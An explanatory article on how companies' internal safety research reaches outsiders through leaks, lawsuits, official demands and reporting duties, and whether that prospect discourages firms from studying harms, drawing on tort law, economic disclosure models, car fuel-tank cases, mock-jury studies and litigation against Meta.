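# Compelled disclosure of internal safety research and companies' incentives to study harms

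## What is internal safety research, and how do outsiders get to see it?

Internal safety research is any study, test, survey or data analysis that a company carries out or pays for to learn whether its product causes harm. Most of it never leaves the company. Some comes out through compelled disclosure, which means that the company did not choose to release it. An employee may leak it, an opponent may obtain it in a lawsuit, an official may demand it, or a law may require the company to hand it over.

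The people best placed to notice a product's harms early often work for the firm that sells it, so governments and injured customers want to see their findings. But a firm that expects its findings to be used in court or reported in the press may change what it studies, or stop studying harms. Lawyers and economists have argued about that possibility for decades, in disputes over cigarettes, medicines and industrial chemicals, and more recently over social media and AI.

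The research takes very different forms. A chemical manufacturer may dose rats with a solvent for months and then examine their livers for tumours. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) receives such results in documents ranging from short memos to full laboratory reports.

A user survey is a cheaper way to study harm. Jason Sattizahn, a researcher from 2018 to 2024 at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told a US Senate subcommittee that 44% of people using Meta's virtual-reality headsets reported some harm in the previous three weeks (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). The harms ranged from rudeness (39%) to physical sexual advances (14%). In another of his studies, 9% of users of Facebook Marketplace, the site's buying and selling section, reported at least one bad experience in a month. He applied that rate to roughly a billion shoppers to estimate that about 90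 million people were affected, which is valid only if the people who answered the survey resemble those who did not.

An AI model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. A developer might write several hundred messages in the voice of a distressed thirteen-year-old, send them to its chatbot, and count the replies that encourage self-harm.

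### What a company knew, and what it should have known

Most American lawsuits over harmful products fall under tort law, the mainly state-level rules on compensation for wrongful injury. In a negligence claim, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the injury. Under strict liability, a customer hurt by a defective product can recover damages from the seller without proving carelessness. Damages normally compensate for the loss, but if the defendant behaved especially badly, a court may add punitive damages solely as punishment. Constitutional or statutory limits may cap punitive damages.

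In principle, then, a company's knowledge matters under negligence and hardly at all under strict liability, but the distinction is less clear in cases about missing warnings. Carol Ann Feldman's teeth turned grey after her father, a doctor, gave her the antibiotic Declomycin when she was small. Its maker, Lederle, replied that nobody had known of the side effect when it wrote its literature for doctors. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court asked whether Lederle had actual or constructive knowledge of the danger. A company has constructive knowledge of a danger if it should have known about it from information it had or could reasonably have obtained. The court held manufacturers to the standard of an expert in the field, who keeps up with the science and may have to run tests. Under that standard, it wrote, negligence and strict liability are nearly equivalent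 in warning cases. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the California Supreme Court likewise required actual or constructive knowledge before a company could be strictly liable for failing to warn.

So ignorance is an incomplete defence, but it can still help a company, because constructive knowledge is usually easier to dispute than the company's own report. Feldman's expert thought that Lederle should have begun investigating by 1956, when a paper described tetracycline, the drug family that includes Declomycin, building up in the growing teeth of mice. Lederle's expert answered that the work on tooth discoloration before 1962 covered only cystic fibrosis patients on massive doses. A dated internal study showing stained teeth would have quickly settled the dispute.

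### Five routes out of the company

| Route | Who sees the research | Can the company predict the exposure? | Which studies does it reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak or whistleblower | Whoever the insider picks, often reporters or legislators, and then the public | No | Past ones |
| Discovery in a lawsuit | The other side and its lawyers; the public if the papers surface in open court | Partly: a risky product invites lawsuits, but their timing and scope are uncertain | Mainly past ones |
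| Official demand or subpoena | An agency or legislature, sometimes the public later | Seldom | Past ones, though some demands also require new written answers |
| Standing duty to report | A regulator, and in some systems the public | Largely, from the text of the law | Mainly future ones, with some older studies |
| Duty to publish | Anyone | Yes | Mainly future ones |

A leak contains only what one person could copy or remember and chose to pass on, so outsiders have to judge a partial record against a company's denial. Sattizahn testified on 9 September 2025 with another former Meta researcher, Cayce Savage, at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing *Hidden Harms* (2025). Five other current and former employees had joined in the disclosure. Sattizahn says that when research in Germany found children facing sexual demands in virtual reality, Meta told him to erase the evidence. Savage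 (2025), answering senators' written questions, quotes a news report in which a Meta spokeswoman calls the researchers' account "mischaracterizations". The spokeswoman adds that privacy law requires a company to delete data collected from under-13s without parental consent, a reply Savage rejects. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the deleted material.

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, and it usually exposes much more of a company's files than a leak does. Rule 26, in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, entitles a party to any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, even if the material could not itself be used as evidence. This can include old surveys and abandoned drafts. A judge may limit who sees confidential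 research, so a plaintiff's lawyers may read a study that the public never sees.

Attorney-client privilege is one of two protections that limit what companies can be made to disclose. It lets a client withhold confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Accountants had discovered that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, was paying foreign officials to win government business. The company's chief lawyer sent managers abroad a confidential questionnaire, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The Court held that privilege covered the answers but not the underlying facts. The tax authorities could still question the same employees, and had already interviewed some 25 of them. By that reasoning, privilege may cover a toxicologist's note asking the company's lawyer about a rat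 study that found tumours, but it does not cover the fact that the rats developed tumours.

Work-product protection covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. It is easier to overcome than attorney-client privilege. The other side can obtain the material if it shows a substantial need and cannot get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship, although the lawyers' opinions stay protected. A company that withholds documents on either ground must describe them well enough for its opponent to contest the claim. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* describes an amendment, in force since December 2025, that makes the parties plan early how and when they will provide these descriptions. Privilege also has a crime-fraud exception, which applies when clients use legal advice to further a crime or fraud.

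Officials can demand company documents without waiting for anyone to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, can issue a civil investigative demand for existing documents and written answers, in investigations that it generally keeps non-public (FTC, 2025). Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets it order companies to file special reports for studies with no particular enforcement purpose. Companies may petition to narrow or quash these orders, and the agency may ask a court to enforce them. The agency can publish parts of what it collects, but the U.S. Code forbids it to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information.

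The FTC used its section 6(b) power to investigate AI chatbots on 11 September 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids*, 2025). It sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta, asking how they measure, test and monitor for harm to children before and after release. It asked what steps, "if any", they had taken to evaluate safety. A company that ran no tests has to say so in answer to that question, but would not have to if asked only for existing documents.

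Legislators also ask for internal research, but a letter from them does not bind a company unless a subpoena follows. Eight days after the September hearing, a group of senators sent Meta a letter demanding all of its internal research on safety risks and on users under 13, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (2025).

A company under a standing duty to report knows before it starts a study what kinds of findings it must disclose. Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act requires anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to tell the EPA at once if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. The agency's guidance generally takes this to mean within 30 days. Research and development work is not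 exempt, according to EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice*, and employees who manage the reporting can be personally liable for failures. The public can read the notices in an online database, and the act limits companies' ability to claim secrecy for health and safety studies.

Under Section 8(e), a company's duty to report begins when it obtains the information. The section does not by itself require anyone to run a test. The duty can also cover old reports, since guidance in EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)* addresses companies that have several studies to submit after buying another business or auditing their own files. The EPA screens every notice, but a notice need not lead to any immediate regulatory action.

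A duty to publish lets outsiders see research without going through a regulator. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to register them on a public website and later post the results there. Registering a trial at the start matters as much as posting its results, because anyone can then notice if the results never appear.

### Four ways a company can respond, and why they are hard to observe

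A company that expects its safety research to be disclosed can stop studying the harm, which is strategic ignorance if the motive is to avoid knowledge that could hurt the company. It can continue the research but shield it from disclosure, typically by running it through lawyers. It can soften the record by cutting a finding or wording the report so that it commits the company to nothing. Or it can study the harm more rigorously so that the work holds up when outsiders read it. One company may do several of these at once in different departments.

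Sattizahn alleges the first three in his testimony. He says that Meta cut questions about emotional harm from his later surveys because the answers were too "risky" to have. He also says that researchers in sensitive areas had to clear plans, data and reports with an assigned legal partner, and that managers told him to present harms found among Meta's users as industry-wide. According to him, the controls tightened after Frances Haugen leaked Facebook research in 2021. Even if every detail is right, the motive for some of these practices is uncertain, since lawyers also review research for ordinary reasons such as privacy law.

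Judges have had to guess how privilege affects companies' internal investigations. In the Upjohn litigation, the court of appeals feared that a wide privilege would encourage senior managers to ignore unpleasant facts. The U.S. Supreme Court thought that without it companies would investigate less deeply and less well, and it repeated an older warning, about lawyers' files, that "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten." The Supreme Court's opinion includes no measurements to support either prediction.

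It is hard to measure how often companies bury bad safety results because outsiders mostly see the companies that get caught. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 companies study their products and 10 of them bury bad results. If insiders leak from half of those 10 and from one in thirty of the other 90, the public sees eight companies, five of which buried results. People could easily conclude that most companies bury bad results, although 90 of the 100 do not.

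The bias can also make a company that surveys its users every month look worse than a rival that never asked, because the surveys produce embarrassing documents and the rival has none. Sattizahn says that Meta opened Horizon Worlds, its main virtual-reality app, to children and to people on phones and computers without any safety research, and that managers told him so directly. Outsiders know about that gap only because someone who had pressed for the research was willing to testify.

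Research also stops because companies cut staff, drop products, or have answered the question they were studying. A budget cut in the year after a leak is therefore weak evidence that the leak caused it, unless comparable teams at companies without leaks kept their budgets. Report totals are also hard to interpret. The EPA received 19,250 initial notices under section 8(e) between January 1977 and November 2013, or roughly 520 a year, but that total doesn't show how many studies companies ran, or how many they considered and decided against.

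## Why might a company prefer not to know?

A simple economic model suggests that companies gain little by hiding safety results, because buyers will treat silence as bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of boxed apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, the buyer can't look inside, and the seller may legally stay silent but not lie. A seller with 100 apples will print that number on the label to get the full price. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 will label it too. The same reasoning applies to 98, then 97, until only the seller of an empty box has nothing to gain from a label. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for safety results, companies would publish them without being legally required to.

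*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold data about his product but can't falsify it. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything he withholds is damaging, so his best strategy is to disclose everything.

Both proofs depend on what buyers know about the seller. In Grossman's, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and in Milgrom's, they can detect when the salesman is withholding information. Milgrom noted that buyers might not be able to check how much data a salesman has, but did not explore that case. Safety research usually fits it. If a chemical maker publishes no cancer study, its customers can't tell whether it ran one and hid the result or never ran one.

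### A model of testing and silence

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) presents a model built around that ambiguity. Each company sells a different product, which causes its buyers an expected harm, h. At first nobody knows any particular product's h, but everyone knows how h varies across products. A company can learn its product's h by paying a testing cost, k, which differs between companies. It can then prove the result to buyers, who otherwise cannot tell whether it ran a test.

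A company makes a profit of π(h) when buyers believe the harm is h. Profit falls as h rises, because buyers subtract the harm they expect from the price they will pay. Under mandatory disclosure, a company that tests must publish the result, so it earns E[π(h)], the average of π(h) over all possible results. If it doesn't test, buyers assume the average harm, E(h), and the company earns π(E(h)). The test is therefore worth E[π(h)] − π(E(h)), and the company runs it if the cost of testing, k, is no higher than that.

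Under voluntary disclosure, a company with a bad result can stay silent, and buyers can't tell it from one that never tested. Buyers allow for this, so they expect a silent company's product to cause somewhat more harm than average, an amount m. A company that tests publishes its result only if the harm it finds, h, is below m. The value of a test is therefore the extra profit from a good result, π(h) − π(m), weighted by the chance of getting one. Because m and the number of companies that test depend on each other, Polinsky and Shavell solve for the two together.

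Testing is always worth more to a company when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. A bad result does the company less damage because it can hide the result, and skipping the test hurts it more because buyers suspect every company that discloses nothing.

Invented numbers can illustrate how large these effects can be. Suppose buyers' values for a harmless version of the product are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The product costs nothing to make, the harm h is either 0 or 0.6 with equal chance, and testing costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.16. At price p, only buyers who value the harmless version at p + h or more will buy the product, which is a share of 1 − p − h. The company earns p(1 − p − h), which peaks at (1 − h)²/4 when p = (1 − h)/2. The company therefore makes 0.25 if buyers think the product is harmless, 0.04 if they expect harm of 0.6, and 0.1225 if they expect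 the average of 0.3.

Under mandatory disclosure, a company that tests makes either 0.25 or 0.04 with equal probability, which averages 0.145. That is only 0.0225 more than it makes without testing, so about 14% of companies test.

Under voluntary disclosure, buyers come to expect harm of 0.4 from a silent company, which leaves it a profit of 0.09. A company that tests makes 0.25 after a good result and 0.09 after a bad one, or 0.17 on average. The test is therefore worth 0.08, and half of all companies run it. The buyers' expectation is correct. Out of every four companies, two never test, one hides a bad result and one publishes a good one. Average harm is 0.3 for each of the two untested companies and 0.6 for the one hiding a bad result, so the three silent companies average 0.4.

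| | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Harm buyers expect from a silent company | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Value of a test to the company | 0.0225 | 0.08 |
| Share of companies that test | 14% | 50% |
| Buyers' value from the product, minus harm | 0.1885 | 0.1950 |
| Spending on tests | 0.0016 | 0.0200 |
| Net welfare | 0.187 | 0.175 |

Mandatory disclosure cuts testing by almost three-quarters in this example but still leaves society better off. Voluntary disclosure produces slightly more value from the products, but companies spend over twelve times as much on tests. Under Polinsky and Shavell's formula for the social value of information, a test is worth at most 0.045, which would justify testing by about 28% of companies. So mandatory disclosure produces too little testing and voluntary disclosure too much. Companies do much of the extra testing because buyers are suspicious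 of those that disclose nothing, and escaping that suspicion benefits the companies more than it benefits buyers.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can give higher welfare. In one of their examples, 90% of buyers value the product at 5 and the rest at 7, while the harm is either 4 or 6. Testing costs 0.2 for half of the companies and 1 for the others. If 80% of products have the lower harm, welfare is 0.79 under mandatory disclosure and 0.70 under voluntary disclosure. If only 25% do, welfare is higher under voluntary disclosure, at 0.163 compared with 0.15. Most buyers then avoid any product that hasn't been shown to be one of the safer ones, so finding those products is valuable. But mandatory disclosure lowers the value of a test to 0.175, which is less than the 0.2 that the cheapest test costs, so no company tests. Polinsky and Shavell found no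 simple rule for which system is better. Anyone who uses the model to argue against a disclosure law therefore needs estimates of what tests cost and how common the dangerous products are.

Cheap tests largely remove the problem. In the illustration, if no test cost more than 0.0225, every company would test under either system. Outsiders could then infer that a silent company had bad results, and unravelling would return.

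Polinsky and Shavell also say that the conflict disappears if the government can regulate testing perfectly, because a disclosure duty then cannot discourage testing. They doubt that regulators know enough to do this well. For example, US rules required bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test for fire resistance but not for the toxicity of the smoke.

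In this model, no company would refuse a free test. Mandatory disclosure makes a test less valuable, but its value stays above zero because knowing the true harm lets a company set a better price. A company that would rather not know, even when the test is free, must have some reason that is not in the model.

### How liability changes the value of a test

The results so far assume that companies pay nothing for the harm they cause. Polinsky and Shavell find that these results change little under a negligence rule. A company that takes the care the courts require owes no damages, so its customers still bear the harm and still want to know how large it is. This finding covers carelessness in making the product, but not failure to warn, which was the issue in the Declomycin case.

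Under strict liability, the company compensates everyone it injures, so buyers no longer need to know the risk and a disclosure requirement makes no difference. Grossman found that full warranties can similarly protect buyers when a seller has no way to prove quality. A strictly liable company still has a reason to test, because it can use the result to estimate how much compensation it will owe and set its price accordingly. In the illustration above, a test is worth 0.0225 and net welfare is 0.187, the same as under mandatory disclosure, even though nothing is published.

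Companies also test so that they can take suitable precautions, a motive Shavell (1992) analysed in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. A company that doesn't know how dangerous its activity is will choose precautions for the average danger, which are excessive if the activity is safe and inadequate if it is not. Shavell found that strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of information, according to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's summary in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (2014), because they pay for both the precautions and the accidents and so keep all the savings from choosing better precautions. Under negligence, the outcome depends on the details of the rule, such as whether courts judge only the precautions or also the decision to investigate. Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued in a related paper that companies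 may even investigate too much under negligence, because a company that learns what care the law requires can take that care and avoid liability altogether.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle add insurance and find that a company may turn down free information about its own risk. A company that doesn't know its risk can buy insurance at an average price. If it investigates, it may learn that its risk is high and face higher costs from then on. For a company that dislikes uncertainty, that prospect can outweigh the benefit of better precautions. This incentive probably matters less to a large company, which can absorb a higher premium, than to a small one. Insurers also commonly reprice policies every year based on past claims, so ignorance doesn't protect a company from the cost of accidents for long.

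### Harm that has already happened

The companies in Polinsky and Shavell's model have no past customers. Real companies often study products they have sold for years, and a bad result can help people who have already been injured sue.

Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of finding a defect. If it finds one, the company can spend $40 million on a fix that avoids $100 million in future liability. The test is worth 0.2 × (100 − 40) − 2, or $10 million, so the company should run it.

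Suppose the finding would come out half the time, through a leak or a lawsuit, and would add $80 million to the damages for injuries that have already happened. That lowers the value of the test by 0.2 × 0.5 × 80, or $8 million, to $2 million. If the finding would add $120 million, the test is worth minus $2 million and the company is better off not running it. The break-even point is $100 million in added damages.

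More reliable disclosure makes this problem worse. If a reporting law made every such finding public, even the $80 million addition would reduce the test's value to the company to minus $6 million. Yet the test would be just as useful to society, because it would still prevent $100 million of harm for $40 million whenever it found a defect, assuming that liability matches the real harm. The added damages only move money from the company to people it injured earlier. Those people may well deserve the money, but the prospect of paying it can stop the company from protecting future customers.

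Courts can offset the effect by holding companies responsible for what they should have known. Suppose a company that skipped the test would face the same extra $120 million in a quarter of the cases where a defect exists. Ignorance then has an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.25 × 120, or $6 million, and running the test becomes $4 million better than skipping it. The incentive depends on how much more a company pays for having known than for having failed to find out. Researchers have tried to measure that difference using mock jurors.

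The incentive to avoid studying harms should be strongest for products with many past users and weakest for products not yet on sale. A company that tests before launch has no earlier injuries to be held liable for, although a report of harm can still be used against it later if it sells the product anyway.

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, applied similar reasoning to companies that police their own staff. A company can be criminally liable for crimes its employees commit at work. Monitoring them discourages some crimes, but it also produces evidence about the rest, which prosecutors may obtain. If employees commit ten crimes a year and the authorities catch one in ten, the company pays an average of one fine a year. Suppose a monitoring programme reduces the crimes to six but raises the chance of detection to one in four. The company now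 pays an average of 1.5 fines a year, although its staff commit 40% fewer crimes. Larger fines would make the programme even less attractive. If the programme cut the crimes to three, however, the company would expect 0.75 fines and might gain from it. Whether monitoring reduces a company's expected fines therefore depends on how much crime it prevents compared with how much it exposes.

### When only the company can prove the harm

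Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that courts often don't know who caused an injury when toxic chemicals are involved, contrary to the model of strict liability. A person who develops cancer decades after exposure must show that the product more likely than not caused it, which requires scientific studies. Some of the uncertainty is unavoidable, since researchers cannot ethically dose people with a suspected poison. But much of it exists because nobody has run standard laboratory tests, and the manufacturer is usually best placed to run them.

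A manufacturer that runs no tests can often avoid liability because the people it may have injured lack evidence. If it runs tests, the results may give those people the evidence they need. Wagner calls these two effects "immunity for ignorance" and a "penalty for knowledge". Careful testing doesn't reliably protect a company. Some courts excuse a manufacturer whose research met the highest standard of its time, but others do not, and a jury may decide that a good programme fell slightly short of that standard.

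Wagner criticises Shavell's 1992 analysis on the ground that strict liability can encourage research only if injured people have some way other than the company's own research to prove what hurt them. Constructive knowledge doesn't solve the problem, because a court that decides a company should have known of a danger still requires proof that the product caused the injury.

The argument applies to harms that appear late and have many possible causes. The owner of a heater that catches fire can usually show what happened without the manufacturer's help, and so can someone with a rare disease that doctors associate with a single substance. In those cases, a company that doesn't test gives up the chance to fix the product and gains little protection in court.

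As evidence, Wagner cites a 1984 survey by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body. In the survey's three groups of largely unregulated industrial chemicals, 76% to 82% of substances had no toxicity information. Manufacturers generally had to test pesticides and drugs before sale, and the figures for these products and their ingredients were lower, at 38% for pesticides and 25% for drugs. Chemicals made in large quantities had received no more testing than those made in small quantities.

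These figures are old, and they don't show that fear of lawsuits caused the gap. By 1996, testing whether a single chemical could cause cancer cost $2 million to $4 million. Customers seldom paid more for a tested chemical, and rivals selling the same substance could use the results for free. A company with no fear of lawsuits might also have chosen not to test. The survey is better evidence that lawsuits and markets together had failed to produce much testing where the law didn't require it.

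Wagner found that regulation could discourage research too. Under the chemical law as it stood in 1997, a company that reported a worrying result could expect demands for further tests or limits on sales. A company with nothing to report usually escaped attention, because the EPA had to show some reason for concern before it could order tests. Wagner's *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2023) proposed that courts use tort law to make companies investigate harms they have deliberately left unstudied.

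### Where the assumptions fail

Polinsky and Shavell assume that a company can prove its results, for example by having a reputable outside body confirm them. But buyers often distrust research a company does on its own product. When they do, a good result raises sales less, which weakens the main commercial reason to test.

They also assume that the government can find out whether a company has a result, while a private auditor cannot certify that it has none. They admit that these two assumptions are in some tension, but defend them on the grounds that the state can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. If companies can also hide results from the state, a disclosure law mainly catches those that keep good records.

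Buyers in the model also think carefully about what silence means, but Wagner suggests that most people assume a product is safe, whether or not anyone has tested it. Daughety and Reinganum (2006), in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, found that even a small share of such buyers raises profits on both safer and less safe products and weakens the incentive to disclose. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, found that a seller is less likely to disclose a possible harm when more of its customers are unaware of it.

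Suppose instead that all buyers in the first illustration assume a silent company's product is harmless, so the company makes 0.25 without testing. Under voluntary disclosure, a test is worth nothing, because a good result only confirms what buyers already believe and the company hides a bad one. Under mandatory disclosure, a test lowers the company's average profit to 0.145, a loss of 0.105, so the company would refuse even a free test. Ignorance is therefore most attractive when customers have not thought about the danger and the law would force the company to disclose what it finds.

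The models also treat a company as a single person who weighs costs and benefits. Wagner cites a study of nine companies by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who found that design work was split among so many departments that senior managers could wrongly assume someone had tested for safety. Managers may also expect to change jobs before a slow-acting harm appears. So research can be missing even though nobody decided against it. A research team can also study a harm that senior managers would rather leave unstudied, as Sattizahn says he did at Meta.

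Polinsky and Shavell's model assumes that only the company can discover the harm. If outsiders are likely to find it anyway, a company that avoids looking gains some time but loses the chance to fix the product early. Outside research on chemicals was too slow to put much pressure on companies to do their own studies. According to Wagner, by 1987 the US government had run animal cancer tests on 308 of the 594 substances its agencies had nominated, and each study took six to eight years. Outsiders can study some other products much faster. For instance, anyone with an account can put test questions to a public chatbot, although only its developer can see how most people use it.

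## Do courts punish companies for having studied a harm?

The kind of claim determines how much more a company pays for a harm it knew about than for one it failed to discover.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove about knowledge | How far ignorance helps the company |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for a defective product | Usually nothing | Hardly at all |
| Failure to warn | The company knew of the danger or should have known | Somewhat, if experts disagree about what it should have known |
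| Deceptive statements, under New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act | The company knew its statement was misleading, or would have known with reasonable diligence | Somewhat |
| Public nuisance, under New Mexico's judge-made law | Nothing | Hardly at all |
| Public nuisance, under New Mexico's statute | The company acted knowingly | Considerably |
| Punitive damages | Usually, the company consciously or recklessly disregarded a danger | Considerably |

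A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares, such as the right to reasonably clean air.

Internal research is most dangerous to a company in a claim for punitive damages. A dated study can prove that managers knew of a danger and kept selling the product anyway. Conscious disregard is much harder to prove without such a study, although jurors may think it reckless to skip an obvious test. Ignorance helps less in failure-to-warn cases, because a company can be liable for dangers it should have known about (constructive knowledge), as in the Declomycin case. But ignorance can still defeat the claim where, as Wagner argued, only the company could have proved what caused the injury.

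### The fuel-tank cases

Two lawsuits over car fires did much to persuade American companies that studying a danger is legally risky. One involved the Pinto, a small car that Ford sold in the 1970s with its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it. A California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy who was severely burned in a Pinto. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the reduced award in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). The evidence included Ford's own crash tests, in which tanks had leaked, and estimates that repairs would have cost a few dollars per car.

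The case is better known for a memo about rollovers in American cars and light trucks, which Ford wrote for a federal regulator that was considering a new rule. In it, Ford valued 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burned vehicles at $49.5 million, and compared that with the $137 million cost of an $11 part on 12.5 million vehicles. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, recalls the "tremendous controversy" over the revelation that Ford had used such an analysis to reject an $11 change to the Pinto, but the memo was not about the Pinto in particular.

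General Motors faced a similar claim over a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. One of its engineers had multiplied 500 deaths a year in fuel-fed fires by $200,000 per death, then divided the total by the 41 million GM cars on the road to get about $2.40 per car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to about $1.1 billion. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, attributes the jury's award partly to the company's analysis of fire risks and the cost of design changes.

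Viscusi, an economist, also describes a case against Chrysler over a six-year-old boy who died after the rear door of a minivan opened in a crash. Chrysler had considered a stronger latch, which would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents per vehicle, but decided that the existing latch posed no significant risk. The family's lawyers argued that Chrysler had calculated that concealing the defect and fighting the lawsuits would be cheaper than fixing it. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which a federal appeals court overturned in 2001.

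All three companies had studied a danger and decided not to fix it, so the cases cannot show how a jury would treat a company that fixed a danger it had studied. The original awards are also a poor guide to what companies finally pay, although managers who read about a $4.8 billion verdict may not follow the case through the appeals.

### What mock jurors did

To isolate the effect of the analysis, Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service an account of a car accident and varied whether the company had done a risk analysis and, if so, what kind. Such an analysis compares the cost of a safety improvement with the value of preventing the deaths and injuries it would avert. Viscusi argues that if a sound analysis shows the improvement costs more than it is worth, the company was not negligent and certainly should not pay punitive damages.

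According to the working-paper summary, the mock jurors awarded punitive damages more often when the company had weighed risks against costs. The abstract of the published article makes the weaker claim that even a sound analysis, for which a company might expect credit, did not make punitive damages less likely.

Companies that placed a higher value on life also faced larger penalties. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust it too little. Suppose one company values a life at $1 million and another at $3 million, and a $20 million repair would prevent ten deaths. Only the second company would make the repair. If the repair cost $40 million, neither would, and Viscusi's finding implies that jurors would then impose the larger award on the second company, even though its policy saves more lives.

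In a later experiment in Viscusi's *Punitive Damages* (2002), mock jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the amounts varied with how lawyers presented the analysis at trial. In a second experiment in the same article, jurors were unwilling or unable to follow model instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about safety research. Viscusi's jurors reacted to a company that had put a price on lives and declined to spend more. A survey of how many teenagers lose sleep over an app contains no such price, and jurors might react to it differently. A proper test of strategic ignorance would have to compare three companies with the same product and injury: one that chose not to measure the harm, one that measured it, and one that measured it and warned its customers.

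Viscusi questioned people individually, but real juries deliberate. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson's review of a book by Viscusi and four colleagues that drew on some twenty mock-jury experiments, reports that deliberation increased both the size and the variability of awards. We can't tell from this whether deliberation widens the gap in awards between companies that analysed a risk and companies that did not. Judges also review juries' decisions, and Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that a sample of state judges made fewer errors than jurors in assessing damages.

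Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* disputes Reid Hastie and Viscusi's claim that juries set punitive damages badly because an accident looks more predictable once it has happened. Exxon, which was contesting a punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, paid for part of the wider body of mock-jury studies. The US Supreme Court declined to rely on those studies when it decided the case in 2008 because Exxon had helped fund them.

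### The New Mexico case against Meta

Lawsuits over social media provide more direct evidence, because Meta had studied its young users for years and the studies were presented in court. New Mexico sued the company in December 2023. According to a New Mexico Department of Justice briefing, the state targeted Meta's own conduct in designing and maintaining its products because Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Internal documents are an obvious source of evidence about such conduct.

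A jury first heard claims that Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms. The judge told jurors to count the New Mexicans under 18 who had used a platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. On 24 March 2026, the jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The penalty therefore depended on how many young people Meta had misled, not on how much research it had done.

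Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the public nuisance claim without a jury. His ruling of 6 August, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, cites a good deal of internal research:

- A 2018 report described features such as autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like".
- Tests in June 2019 found that teenagers made up 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who cultivate children for sexual abuse.
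- A presentation from May 2020 drew on nearly 80 of Meta's product studies and described teenagers as "very vulnerable" because their brains were still developing.
- A presentation from August 2022 found behaviour associated with problematic use in 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week.

The judge used this material mainly to establish how the features worked and what Meta knew about them. In deciding that the platforms had contributed to a mental health crisis, he relied much more on outside evidence, including state health surveys, two warnings from the US Surgeon General, and testimony from teachers, doctors and police officers. One expert used a 2023 state survey and the medical literature to estimate that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies had not definitively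 established causation, but the judge found their approach too narrow.

Wagner's account of toxic chemicals therefore fits this case poorly. The state did not need Meta's research to measure teenagers' health or social media use, so Meta might still have lost on causation if it had run no studies. Some of the evidence about specific features would have been harder to replace, because outsiders could not easily have counted the teenagers whom Instagram recommended to predatory adults.

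In New Mexico, Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm. The court allocated $420 million to treatment, $90 million to screening, and the rest to prevention, referrals and running the programme. It started from an economist's estimate of what such services cost and shortened the 15-year period the state had proposed. The amount did not depend on what Meta knew. The judge found a nuisance under the statute, which requires knowledge, and also under judge-made law, which has no such requirement.

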